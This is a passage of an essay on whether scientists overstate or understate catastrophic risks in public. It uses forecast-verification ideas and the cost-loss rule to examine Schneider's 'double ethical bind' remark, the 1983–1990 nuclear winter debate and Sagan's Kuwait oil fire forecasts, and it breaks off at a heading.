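# Whether scientists overstate or understate catastrophic risks in public

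## What counts as overstating or understating a risk

Scientists sometimes warn the public about events that could kill millions of people or damage societies for generations, such as nuclear war, a pandemic or rapid sea level rise. Critics accuse them of overstating these risks or of understating them. In 1983 Richard Turco and four colleagues, known as TTAPS after their initials, calculated that smoke from a large nuclear war could chill the northern continents below freezing, and critics charged them with dramatizing uncertain results. Climate scientists have faced the same accusation for decades, but they have also been accused of understating the danger. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), the NASA climate modeler James Hansen argued that "scientific reticence" keeps researchers from telling the public about dangers they take seriously in private. In *Climate change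 prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues proposed that the norms of science push predictions toward the less alarming side, which they called "erring on the side of least drama".

Each charge compares what a scientist said with something else, and the people who make the charge often leave that something else unstated.

### Three yardsticks

Overstating a risk means presenting it as larger or more certain than a given standard supports, and understating it means presenting it as smaller or less certain. Three standards are common: the evidence available at the time, the speaker's own belief, and the later outcome.

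The same warning can overstate a risk by one standard and understate it by another, so critics who call it alarmist and critics who call it timid could both be right. Suppose published models predict that a flood will crest at 2 meters. A hydrologist distrusts the models and privately expects 4. She tells the town to prepare for 3, and the river crests at 2.5. She overstated the flood relative to the evidence and the outcome, but understated it relative to her own belief.

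Weather forecasters have long used similar distinctions. *What is a good forecast* (Murphy 1993) separates three kinds of goodness: consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's real judgment; quality, the match between the forecast and what happened; and value, the benefit to the people who use it. Consistency is the yardstick of belief, and quality is the yardstick of outcome. Value matters for deciding when to warn, but it does not measure truth. Evidence needs a separate yardstick because a sincere forecaster can hold a belief that the data do not support.

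Belief is the hardest of these to check, since outsiders hear the statement and not the judgment behind it. Brooks and Doswell (1996) examined a set of weather forecasts and wrote that they could say nothing about consistency, the match between a forecast and the forecaster's judgment. Occasionally there is some evidence of what scientists believe but don't say publicly. Hansen recalls a scientific meeting in the late 1980s, after he had told Congress that human-made greenhouse gases were already warming the planet. Participants told a journalist that in a secret ballot most of the room would agree that the warming was probably there. It bothered them that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". This is a few people's guess about their colleagues, but judging a public statement by the speaker's belief requires evidence of roughly this kind.

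### Warnings that do not come true

The flood forecast is fairly easy to check against the outcome, because the forecast and the river are both measured in meters. Many warnings of catastrophe state a probability instead. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster this decade at 5%, another puts it at 0.1%, and no disaster happens. Both experts expected this, since the first thought it 95% likely and the second 99.9%. Someone who initially thought the two experts equally likely to be right should now lower the first expert's chance of being right from 50% to 48.7%. A false alarm (a warning of an event that then does not happen) is therefore almost no evidence against a small probability. A disaster would have favored the first expert by fifty to one.

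It takes many forecasts to test an expert's probabilities. If the first expert issues a hundred independent warnings, with an accurate 5% probability for each, about five disasters should follow, and the chance of seeing none is only about 0.6%. Forecasters call the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies "reliability". Roulston and Smith (2004) point out in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* that even perfect probability forecasts produce false alarms. They dislike the term "false alarm" because it encourages people to think they can evaluate a single probability forecast.

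A series of forecasts also makes it possible to measure bias in one direction, which a single forecast can't show. The guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives an invented example of a year of daily rain forecasts. The forecasters predict rain on 120 days and are right on 82 of them and wrong on 38. It rains on 105 days, including 23 when they didn't predict it. The ratio of 120 to 105 is 1.14, so they predict rain slightly too often.

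Catastrophes are too rare to provide a series of 365 cases. Pooling warnings about different subjects would give a longer record, but the same guide cautions that pooling unlike cases can mask differences in performance. A good average across nuclear war, epidemics and sea level might hide the fact that warnings were usually exaggerated in one field and too cautious in another.

### Tails and conditions

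A scientist describing a range of possible results can talk about the central estimate, which is the result thought most likely, or the tail, which is the unlikely but extreme end. Climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, has a customary central value of about 3 °C. Brysse and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment, a large set of runs of simplified climate models, that gave a probability of nearly 5% that the true value exceeds 8 °C. That figure is used here to illustrate a tail, not as a current estimate. Mentioning only the 3 °C hides the tail, while mentioning only the 8 °C, without the 5%, presents an unlikely outcome as the expected one. But a claim about the tail should be judged against the evidence about the tail, so exceeding the central estimate does not by itself make it an overstatement.

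The tail can also account for most of the risk. If a hazard has a 95% chance of causing 10 units of damage and a 5% chance of causing 1,000, the average damage is 59.5 units, and the tail contributes 50 of them. A report that covered only the likely case would leave out most of the risk.

A conditional projection describes what would follow if a given scenario occurred, whereas a forecast is a claim that something will occur. Santer and Ehrlich (2014), in *Stephen Schneider*, quote a 1988 editorial by John Maddox in *Nature*, which introduces its list of the expected effects with the words "If there were a nuclear war". No such war has happened, so no outcome can show whether TTAPS overstated the cold, and a critic has to argue from the evidence or from what the scientists believed. Climate projections are also conditional, on a path of future emissions. A high-emissions projection would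 fail if emissions followed that path and the warming differed from what was projected, but it has not failed if governments cut emissions and the planet warms less.

### When a warning is worth its cost

Weather forecasters use the cost-loss rule to decide how small a probability still justifies a warning. Roulston and Smith explain it through Aesop's shepherd boy. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L from an event with probability p, villagers who ignore the boy face an expected loss of p times L, while villagers who run to the hillside pay C whether or not there is a wolf. The boy should therefore shout when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. With six villagers each losing an hour's work worth $10, and three sheep worth $200 each at risk, the threshold is 60/600, or 10%. A boy who follows this rule could be wrong nine times out of ten. The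 villagers in the fable stopped responding when about two in three alarms were false, although by this arithmetic they should have kept running to the hillside.

For a catastrophe the threshold can be far lower. If precaution costs 1 and the loss is 100, the threshold is 1%. At a risk of 2% the expected loss is 2, twice the cost of precaution, so the warning is worth giving. On average, 49 of every 50 such warnings will be false alarms, but over those 50 warnings the community spends 50 on precautions and avoids one loss of 100.

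The rule supports giving the warning, but not telling people that the event is likely. Someone who says "there is a 2% chance, and you should prepare" has not overstated the risk. Someone who says "it is coming" has overstated it by every measure except the outcome, and by that measure too unless the event happens. However, CAWCR's guide accepts that forecasters may deliberately overforecast a rare event, such as fog at an airport, when a miss would have serious consequences.

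*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to epidemics. It scores a model by comparing what a decision-maker would expect to spend if they acted on its forecasts with what they would expect to spend if they relied on historical frequencies. A negative score means the model is a worse guide than historical frequencies.

The simple rule assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold in the example doubles to 2% and the warning just breaks even. The rule also compares only averages, which may not be enough for a town that can survive many small costs but not one ruinous loss. In 2025 work on repeated warnings of severe events, Stephenson therefore derives the variance of the total loss as well as its expected value.

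It also assumes that people obey warnings. Roulston and Smith instead let compliance fall as false alarms mount. In one version of their model, with a cost-loss ratio of 1%, a mildly impatient public and fairly frequent high-probability forecasts, the best threshold for issuing a warning rises to about 30%, and using it cuts expected costs by more than half. The case for holding back is weaker when confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, because raising the threshold then saves less than 5%. Warnings of catastrophe are probably closer to this case. They concede that nobody understands well how compliance responds to false alarms, and they would prefer forecasters to publish the probability and leave the decision to the people who bear the costs.

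Researchers follow a different convention about which mistakes to avoid. A Type 1 error is to conclude that an effect is real when it is not, and a Type 2 error is to miss a real effect. Standard statistical tests guard mainly against the first, often by requiring 95% or even 99% confidence, and Brysse and colleagues note that some statisticians regard a Type 2 error as merely a missed opportunity. This convention protects science from fads and does little harm when a delay has no serious consequences. It fits badly with public warnings, because a scientist can follow good research practice and still warn too late. A 95% confidence level cannot be compared directly with a 1% warning threshold, since it is not a 95% probability that the danger is real. But the research convention requires the same confidence however much harm a missed danger would do, whereas the cost-loss rule lowers the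 threshold for a warning as the potential loss grows.

### Schneider's double ethical bind

In an October 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine, the climatologist Stephen Schneider gave the best-known account of how this conflict feels to a scientist talking to a reporter. Critics have cited it ever since as proof that climate scientists exaggerate on purpose.

Schneider reprinted the whole passage in 1996 in *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society. He had told *Discover* that scientists promise the whole truth, including "the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts", but are also human beings who want to reduce the risk of a disastrous change in the climate. He said they need public support to do that, and media coverage to get it. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he continued, along with simplified, dramatic statements and "little mention of any doubts we might have".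 He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve, and said that each scientist must decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest". He added, "I hope that means being both."

Hostile quotations usually drop that last sentence. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) prints the original beside a version from the *Detroit News*, which had cut the closing hope, the words "double ethical bind" and the explanation of what scientists were trying to achieve. The economist Julian Simon went further in *APS News*, attributing to Schneider the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print. In *Google and the quote doctors* (2005), John Q used matching omissions to trace the shortened text from one commentator to the next, and found that hardly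 any had checked the source.

A forensic scientist who commented under John Q's post thought Schneider's statement was damaging even with the missing words restored. The commenter argued that a scientist should say that the temptation exists and that one must resist it, and that hoping to be honest is not enough. The objection has some force, because "we have to" can describe a pressure or recommend giving in to it. Schneider insisted that he meant the first. He was complaining, he wrote, that nobody gets enough time in the media to cover all the caveats or present all the plausible threats, so a short interview can overstate or understate a risk. He proposed using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing progressively longer pieces, from editorials to books, for readers who want the detail. He also urged scientists to tell audiences that "what are the odds" is a scientific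 question and "what to do" is a choice of values, which is close to the division of labor that Roulston and Smith recommend.

Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson used fuller climate models to revise the estimated cooling over land after a nuclear war from 25–30 °C down to 5–15 °C in summer. Santer and Ehrlich cite this revision against critics who later called Schneider an alarmist. Paul Ehrlich was his friend and Stanford colleague, but the revision is in print, and someone trying to frighten people would have had little reason to publish it.

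### Who is speaking

Schneider was describing the position of an individual scientist, who has a reputation to protect and research to fund. People disagree about whether those interests encourage scientists to overstate risks or understate them. Climate skeptics allege that exaggerating brings scientists attention and grant money. Hansen, by contrast, says the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund his group's research after he published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels.

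An assessment panel such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarizes climate research for governments, has to find wording that many authors will accept. It has no single private belief to compare its reports with, but its members have beliefs of their own. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that for many scenarios the scientists' best guesses were worse than the figures in recent IPCC reports. Brysse and colleagues suspect that caution affects such groups more than individuals, though they present this as a matter for further research.

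A company has a financial stake in how dangerous the public thinks its product is, and it often benefits when the risk is understated. When car manufacturers sued California's air regulator, their lawyer challenged Hansen to name one glaciologist who had publicly agreed that unchecked emissions would probably raise the sea by more than a meter this century. Hansen could not name one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern about the ice sheets when he talked with scientists privately. Their public silence gave the manufacturers an argument. But a company can also profit from overstatement, if a frightening account of what its product can do persuades customers and investors that the product is powerful.

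## Nuclear winter, 1983 to 1990

In 1982 the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would start enormous fires, and that the smoke might block much of the sunlight over the Northern Hemisphere. Earlier studies had concentrated on radioactive fallout, dust and damage to the ozone layer. Crutzen and Birks did not calculate how far temperatures would fall. Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan did so the following year in a paper known by their initials, TTAPS, and Turco named the result nuclear winter. Sagan, an astronomer already famous for the television series *Cosmos*, publicized the idea.

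Critics attacked both the calculation and the way Sagan presented it. These complaints need separate answers, since a scientist can present a sound calculation badly.

### How smoke could cool the ground

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) breaks the hypothesis into steps. Nuclear explosions set cities on fire. The fires turn a small part of the fuel into smoke containing black soot. Hot air carries the soot upward, winds spread it around the hemisphere, and it absorbs sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground.

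Soot absorbs visible light strongly but lets most infrared radiation through, so sunlight warms the smoke instead of the ground, while the ground keeps losing heat to space. In *Nuclear winter*, a review for *Physics Today*, Levi and Rothman (1985) call this an inverse greenhouse effect. Smoke higher in the atmosphere cools the surface more and lasts longer. In a deliberately crude calculation, they found that a smoke layer above the atmosphere's greenhouse gases cooled the surface from 30 °C to −39 °C, while the same layer below those gases cooled it only to 9 °C. Rain normally clears soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but fine particles in the stratosphere, above about 13 km, can stay up for more than a year.

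Researchers estimate the amount of smoke by multiplying the area burned by the fuel consumed per unit of area, the fraction of that fuel that becomes smoke, and the fraction of the smoke that rain does not wash out immediately. For the outer parts of cities, TTAPS assumed that 228,000 square kilometers burned, with 15 kg of fuel consumed per square meter, 4.5% of the fuel becoming smoke, and 75% of the smoke remaining after rain. That comes to about 115 million tonnes. City centers and forests brought the total to roughly 210 million.

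Spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere, this smoke would amount to about 0.8 grams per square meter. If each gram absorbs as much light as a black sheet of 2 square meters, the absorption optical depth is about 1.6. Light falls off exponentially with this number, so about 20% of direct sunlight gets through when the sun is overhead. When the sun is low enough to double the light's path through the smoke, only about 4% does. With a quarter of the smoke, about 67% of the overhead sunlight would get through. An error in estimating the smoke from the fires could therefore make the difference between deep gloom and a hazy day.

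### What TTAPS calculated

The baseline case was a war of 5,000 megatons (a megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT), with about 10,400 explosions and a fifth of the yield falling on urban or industrial targets. TTAPS fed the resulting smoke and dust into a one-dimensional model, which represents the atmosphere as a single vertical column of air. This kind of model tracks heat and particles moving up and down but has no winds to carry smoke sideways. TTAPS assumed the smoke covered the hemisphere evenly from the start. It used annual average sunlight and treated land and ocean separately, so the land in the model got no warmth from the sea.

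In the simulation, average land temperature fell from about 13 °C to near −20 °C within about a month and was still below normal after a year. Smoke caused most of the cooling. With dust but no smoke, the temperature fell by at most 7 °C. The severe cooling therefore depended on the fires, for which the data were poorest.

*Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, *Science*, 1983) called its results "necessarily imprecise" in the abstract but described the most probable effects as serious. The team ran about 50 cases to cover different wars and different values for the uncertain inputs. Their model left out the oceans, so they made a rough correction, estimating that the temperature drop would be about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller near coasts.

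### How the public heard about it

On October 30, 1983, the Sunday supplement *Parade* published Sagan's article. The question on the cover was whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. More than 10 million Americans received the supplement, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*. A two-day conference opened in Washington the next day. Sagan told scientists and reporters there that he wished his account were only a Halloween ghost story, according to Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. *Science* published the paper on December 23, nearly eight weeks after the *Parade* article.

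TTAPS had written a technical report in March, and almost 100 scientists had examined the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April. But specialists who had not been invited had no journal article to check when they read in *Parade* that the conclusions were broadly agreed.

The publicity was organized, too. In *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), the physicist Russell Seitz, one of the most persistent critics, writes that it began when the president of the Audubon Society sent the Crutzen and Birks article to Robert Scrivner of the Rockefeller Family Fund, who brought together a group of foundations. In Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a publicist named Porter says that reporters returning from the US invasion of Grenada had run out of news, and that the conference gave them something to write about. Organized publicity is not evidence that a result is wrong,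 but it makes the wording of the public version more important.

### Three versions of one result

Sagan also wrote a long article for the winter 1983–84 issue of *Foreign Affairs*, a journal read by diplomats and defense officials. The caveats differ among the three publications.

| | TTAPS in *Science* (abstract) | Sagan in *Parade* | Sagan in *Foreign Affairs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold after a large war | Land "can reach" −15 to −25 °C in many cases | −25 °C in the baseline case, below freezing for months even in summer | A drop of about 40 °C, which winds might reduce to 30 °C |
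| Threshold | "may be very low", about 100 megatons on cities | "is very low" | "Very roughly" 500 to 2,000 warheads |
| Human survival | "a serious threat to human survivors" | "a real possibility" of extinction | Extinction "cannot be excluded" |
| Limits of the work | "necessarily imprecise" | Effects might be milder, but further harm is likelier | One-dimensional model, with no sideways spreading |

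In "Nuclear Winter", published in *Parade*, Sagan (1983) warned readers that he and his colleagues might have left out something important, but added that previous experience suggested further harmful effects were more likely. He cited a 1954 bomb test at Bikini Atoll, which had about twice the expected yield and dropped fallout on an inhabited island more than 200 km away, and scientists' slowness to see the danger to the ozone layer. He blamed a "tradition of conservatism" that suits ordinary science but is harder to defend when billions of lives are at stake.

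A few weeks later, Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* article, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, opened with what looks like the opposite rule, that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. The cost-loss rule reconciles the two, since a danger can be worth preparing for without being likely. But Sagan told his readers that winds might reduce the cooling by some 30%, then left this correction out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety". A margin of safety belongs in a decision about what to do, not in a temperature estimate. However, he also left out an effect that could have made the cold last longer, and he disclosed both omissions.

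The 100-megaton case was the least adequately explained. Sagan told *Parade* readers that a war using less than 1% of the world's arsenals, with small airbursts over cities, would bring cold and dark "almost as severe" as the 5,000-megaton war. Levi and Rothman examined how a war with 2% of the baseline's explosive yield could produce 60% of its smoke. All 1,000 bombs, of 100 kilotons each, had to explode over the built-up centers of cities. TTAPS had also changed its assumptions, doubling the fuel density and the share of each city counted as center, and more than doubling the fraction of burned material that stayed in the air as smoke. Under the baseline assumptions, the same fires would have produced just over a tenth as much smoke. Despite its low yield, the attack would, by Levi and Rothman's estimate, burn the centers of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people.

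Among other differences, the 100-megaton case assumed that 3.3% of burned material rises as smoke, compared with 1.1% in the baseline. *Foreign Affairs* gave these figures in the notes to a table, but *Parade* readers had no way of knowing that the two wars used different assumptions.

Sagan based most of his policy argument on a threshold. He wrote that soot and dust would have only minor effects up to a certain amount, but that the effects would grow rapidly beyond it. He put the threshold at around 500 to 2,000 warheads. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, so he called for cuts of more than 90%. He repeatedly described the threshold as rough, and argued that prudent governments should assume it lay below the bottom of his range. But he also drew it on a graph of the arsenals, named the region above it the "Doomsday Zone", and wrote that the United States had crossed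 it around 1953.

The statements about extinction came from a group of biologists, not from the climate model. The biologists had reviewed the TTAPS results and published a companion paper in *Science*, and Sagan quoted their wording in *Foreign Affairs*. "A real possibility" is close in meaning to "cannot be excluded", but it sounds like a finding rather than an admission of ignorance. None of these publications gave a probability.

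### The scientific objections

Some critics doubted the estimates of smoke. TTAPS assumed that 500,000 square kilometers of forest would burn. A more detailed study by Small and Bush in 1985 put the figure at no more than 70,000 for an attack of 4,100 megatons on targets outside cities. Several warheads might also hit the same city, so the areas they burned would overlap; military planners may have aimed 60 at Moscow alone. Levi and Rothman combined the plausible ranges for every input and found that the smoke could total from 4 to 318 million tonnes. The top of that range would be worse than the TTAPS baseline. Near the bottom, the climate might barely change, or even warm slightly under thin, low smoke.

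Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, argued in *Nature* in 1984 that rain might wash out much of the smoke, so a severe change in climate was doubtful. The objection was reasonable at the time because nobody had good measurements of how rain would remove soot from a burning city. Sagan had opened his *Foreign Affairs* article with Teller's 1947 remark that an atomic war might endanger "the survival of man".

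The most influential objections came from Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, who used three-dimensional models with winds, oceans and seasons. Their first results mostly supported TTAPS. Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984), in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, found that continental interiors could drop well below freezing within days in any season. But they held a thick band of smoke in place rather than letting the winds move it.

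In Thompson's next simulations, in 1985, the smoke could travel. With 180 million tonnes of smoke in July, land between 30 and 60 degrees north cooled by 23 °C. With 60 million tonnes it cooled by 14 °C, and with 540 million by 26 °C. These figures show no sharp threshold. Sagan had put the threshold at about 100 million tonnes, but Thompson found severe cooling below that. If the effects grow gradually, a war below Sagan's threshold could be worse than his argument implied. In a related experiment with the smoke held in place, the cooling was about 25 °C in July but only 4 °C in January.

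These simulations did not yet account for rain removing smoke from the air. As the models improved, estimates of summer cooling fell to the 5–15 °C mentioned earlier. In their own *Foreign Affairs* article, *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) concluded that the global apocalypse described in the first papers was now very improbable. They saw no real prospect of human extinction and no plausible threshold, but still expected serious effects on climate.

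### The objections to the publicity and the politics

Other critics objected more to how scientists had behaved. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at MIT, wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that research on nuclear winter had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity. In *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown*, Seitz quotes Emanuel and George Rathjens, an MIT arms control specialist who considered it the worst misrepresentation of science to the public in his memory. Neither man was predisposed to oppose the message. Sagan had thanked both Rathjens and Teller in *Foreign Affairs* for discussing or reviewing an early version of the article.

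Teller also had a political objection, that using speculative theories of worldwide destruction to call for a particular policy damaged the reputation of science. Sagan had indeed moved quickly from the results of a one-dimensional model to recommendations about the size of the world's arsenals. But the policy did not rest wholly on the model, because anyone who expected blast and fire alone to kill hundreds of millions of people already had a reason to want fewer warheads.

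Seitz (1986), in *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, an article for the *Wall Street Journal*, opened by quoting Sagan's rule about higher standards of evidence and declared that the theory "has been laid to rest". He had good grounds for attacking the 100-megaton claim, but the evidence fell well short of justifying his dismissal of the whole theory. He understated the risk relative to the revised models, which still gave cooling of many degrees over whole continents after a summer war.

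Critics also questioned the independence of the support Sagan cited. In *Foreign Affairs* he thanked Soviet colleagues for organizing "independent confirmations". In a 1985 report to Congress quoted by Scouras and colleagues, the US Department of Defense complained that the Soviets had merely mirrored American technical work and exploited it for propaganda. The Pentagon had its own interest in the matter because it was defending its nuclear policy. But it did not dismiss the hypothesis, and argued that possible climate effects strengthened the case for deterrence.

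*Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, Rueter and Kalil's 1991 review of the strategic debate, found that hawks and doves both drew the conclusions they already favored. Hawks used nuclear winter to argue for limited nuclear options and missile defense, and doves used it to argue for arms control or disarmament.

### The official reviews and the 1990 revision

The National Research Council, the working arm of the US National Academy of Sciences, concluded in its 1985 review that severe effects across the northern land areas were a clear possibility. Its baseline estimate was 180 million tonnes of smoke, close to the TTAPS figure, within a range of 20 million to 650 million. Sagan had told *Foreign Affairs* readers in late 1983 that the Council's panel "has come to similar conclusions". He described the baseline fairly but gave no indication that the upper estimate would be more than thirty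 times the lower one.

The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE) then published an international review in two volumes, in 1985 and 1986. Much of it dealt with farming. Crops can fail at temperatures far above those described in *Parade*, and people in countries that were not bombed could starve if harvests and trade collapsed. Michael MacCracken worked at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory with little obvious motive to promote the idea of nuclear winter. In *The Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1988), he still expected environmental disruption to add significantly to the direct destruction.

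In January 1990, the five original authors published a reassessment, *Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990). It estimated average summer cooling of 10–20 °C over land in the northern mid-latitudes, with local drops of up to 35 °C and freezing temperatures in some regions. The *New York Times* reported this under the headline "Nuclear Winter Theorists Pull Back", but the five authors wrote that their corrections had largely canceled out.

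Several of those corrections did raise the estimated danger. Estimates of some fuels, such as construction lumber, had fallen to a half or a third of the earliest figures, but new laboratory tests suggested that city fires would produce five or six times as much soot per tonne of fuel as TTAPS had assumed. The paper also responded to Teller. Fresh soot repels water, and in one experiment only about 1% of the particles in kerosene soot acted as seeds for cloud droplets. Rain was now expected to remove 10–25% of the soot at the start, compared with the earlier assumption of 25–50% of the smoke. Some evidence suggested that soot from crude oil took up water more readily, which would matter the following year in Kuwait.

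Their central estimate of the optical depth rose to 2.3 as a result, but their estimate of the cooling still fell, mainly because the newer models included oceans and winds. They also questioned the height of the smoke in Thompson and Schneider's work, where half of it started below 2.8 km. Newer simulations of city fires put the midpoint at 4–6 km, where rain would remove less of it.

Sagan's guess that further harmful effects would be found was partly right. By 1990, models predicted that heated smoke would push ozone out of the northern stratosphere and help destroy what remained, cutting the northern ozone layer by 40–50% within three weeks. They also predicted about 75% less summer rain over land in the northern mid-latitudes, and most showed the Asian monsoon failing.

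### What was overstated and what survived

The evidence available in 1983 supported a warning that a large nuclear war might severely cool the northern continents, but not the confidence of Sagan's *Parade* article. Sagan wrote that scientists were still arguing only about "points of detail", yet the amount of smoke was uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and the model had neither winds nor seasons. Even in 1990, Sagan and his co-authors gave a range for the optical depth of 0.24 to 10.4.

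They wrote that year that no revision had changed the predicted effects by more than a factor of 2. This is true if the 1983 prediction is taken, as they took it, to be average cooling of 10–25 °C. But *Parade* readers had seen a temperature of −25 °C, which is 38 °C below the annual average of 13 °C. That drop is two to four times the cooling in the 1990 estimate. The newer simulations also did not support the claim that land would stay below freezing for months after a summer war. The normal summer average is about 25 °C, so the 13 °C drop in their central case leaves 12 °C, and the 22 °C drop in their smokiest case leaves 3 °C. Many places would have frosts, but the average would stay above freezing.

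Sagan cited agricultural scientists who thought that cooling of 12–15 °C would wipe out American wheat and corn. That much cooling is within the 1990 range, so the revised temperatures still implied famine, at least for a large summer war with many burning cities.

The 100-megaton claim held up less well. In 1990 TTAPS still maintained that an attack of that size on city centers, or an even smaller one on oil refineries, could cause an average optical depth of about 1. This supports the idea that targets matter more than megatons. It does not support a fixed number of warheads as the threshold for catastrophe, and Thompson's results count against any sharp threshold. TTAPS had calculated temperatures, light and fallout, but no one had shown how the last survivors would die. Simulations for Australia in the later 1980s gave average cooling of only 2–4 °C. TTAPS concluded in 1990 that indirect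 deaths might exceed those from the bombs themselves, without mentioning extinction. Saying in 1983 that nobody could exclude extinction was defensible as a statement about low-probability outcomes, but calling it a real possibility in a Sunday magazine, without indicating how small the possibility might be, overstated what anyone knew.

Little evidence suggests that Sagan said things he did not believe. He co-authored the 1990 paper, and he risked his reputation on a related forecast about the Kuwait oil fires in 1991. The clearest gap between what he said and what he believed is the 30% correction. It reduces the temperature drop given in *Parade* from 38 °C to about 27 °C, which leaves the land at about −14 °C. Sagan explained the correction in *Foreign Affairs* but gave only the colder figure in *Parade*.

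## The Kuwait oil fires of 1991

The 1991 Kuwait oil fires tested a forecast that relied on some of the same physics as the TTAPS calculations, which no nuclear war has tested. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and threatened to set fire to the country's oil wells if a US-led coalition attacked. Several scientists, including Carl Sagan, predicted what the smoke would do. Iraqi troops lit the first wells in January 1991 and most of the others in late February as they retreated. Firefighters put out the last fire on November 6. Research aircraft had flown through the smoke and measured its effects, so we can compare the warnings with what happened.

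### Sagan in print and on television

Sagan published his forecast in *A Weapon Beyond Control*, in the Los Angeles Times on January 30, 1991. Fine soot absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it. This self-lofting matters because higher smoke travels farther before rain removes it. Sagan expected the wind to carry the smoke over Iran, Pakistan and India as far as southern China. He thought it might well cover all of South Asia, and "perhaps as much as 20% to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere". Droughts would become more frequent beneath it, and farmers could expect frosts in spring and summer. He wrote that one freezing night would be enough to destroy the Asian rice crop.

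Sagan compared this with 1816, the "year without a summer", which followed the eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora. Crops failed from Newfoundland to the Caribbean, and food riots broke out in England and France. He acknowledged that Tambora had thrown far more material higher into the air, but its particles were transparent. He and his colleagues had calculated that a large pall of black oil smoke would let through about the same amount of sunlight as Tambora's particles had.

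Sagan wrote near the end, "Of course, we cannot be certain that this extent of cooling and darkening" would result. But he considered the danger to the food of "hundreds of millions of people" likely enough that "it should affect the war plans" of both sides. He added that military planners take even remote contingencies seriously if the consequences are bad enough. The cost-loss rule supports this reasoning. However, "likely enough" and "remote" suggest quite different probabilities, and Sagan gave no number.

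Carl Sagan was less careful on ABC's *Nightline* on January 22 than in print, where he said the pall "might" spread and the consequences "could be dire". On television he said, in a passage quoted by Discover (1992), "We think the net effects will be very similar" to those of the 1815 Tambora eruption. He described the crop failures and starvation of 1816 and said "that seems to be in the cards", especially for South Asia.

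Richard Turco, who had worked on the forecast with Sagan, blamed the television format, telling Discover that "all the contingencies get dropped out" and a scientist is left with a single prediction. This is partly convincing because Sagan spoke for only about two minutes, but saying "could be" instead of "will be" would have taken no longer. Turco's own figures also sound milder than Sagan's. He calculated that the Middle East might cool by as much as 5 °F (about 3 °C) on average, and that a layer of smoke too thin to notice would spread over the whole hemisphere.

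### The rival forecasts

The atmospheric physicist S. Fred Singer, who debated Sagan on *Nightline*, expected that the smoke would rise only about 900 meters and that rain would remove it within three to five days.

The British Meteorological Office and Lawrence Livermore also concluded that the smoke would probably have little effect on global temperatures, though it might cool the ground nearby considerably, according to *Nuclear winter from gulf war discounted*, a news item in *Science*. Livermore's Michael MacCracken, who took nuclear winter itself seriously, compared the worst plausible cloud to the pollution on a bad day at Los Angeles airport. In February the atmospheric chemist F. Sherwood Rowland told reporters that most scientists expected no worldwide effects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Oil Well Fires Threaten Health, Crops*.

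Some of the reassurance came from institutions tied to a government at war, among them Livermore and the consulting firm Pacific-Sierra Research, whose report for the Pentagon dismissed the likelihood of climate change. *Is someone covering up the smoke?*, in the activist newspaper Green Left, accused the United States of playing down the danger. But British and German modelers also predicted local cooling and no harm to the monsoon, and the Pacific-Sierra report warned of "massive and unprecedented pollution".

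Like Sagan, Paul Crutzen expected the smoke to spread widely. His rough calculations gave a cloud covering half the Northern Hemisphere within 100 days, with cooling of 5–10 °C underneath. Da Silva (1991) reported in *Soot from Kuwaiti oil fires to hit North America in two weeks* that Australian government scientists had used a supercomputer to forecast soot over most of the hemisphere within 14 days.

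John Birks, Crutzen's co-author in 1982, gave the clearest conditional forecast. Roylance (1991), in *Scientists fear crop damage from oil fire*, quoted him as saying significant climatic effects would follow only if the Iraqis ignited 300 to 500 pressurized wells. These would burn 2 million barrels a day and release a million tonnes of soot in a month, after which rain would remove soot as fast as the fires produced it. If the wells burned for several months, Birks expected environmental consequences in Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan and India, with freezing temperatures wherever the clouds lingered for several days.

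Oil experts doubted that the fires would be so large. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Nuclear Winter’ Fears Unfounded*, the drilling engineer Larry Flak said that 1 to 2 million barrels a day would burn at worst. Basil Butler of British Petroleum thought the wells were too spread out for Iraq to sabotage all of them.

Given the evidence available in January, Sagan overstated the danger on television by presenting one of the worst forecasts as the expected result. His article was more defensible because it admitted uncertainty, but it did not indicate that other groups had looked at the same fires and expected little effect outside the region.

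### What the aircraft found

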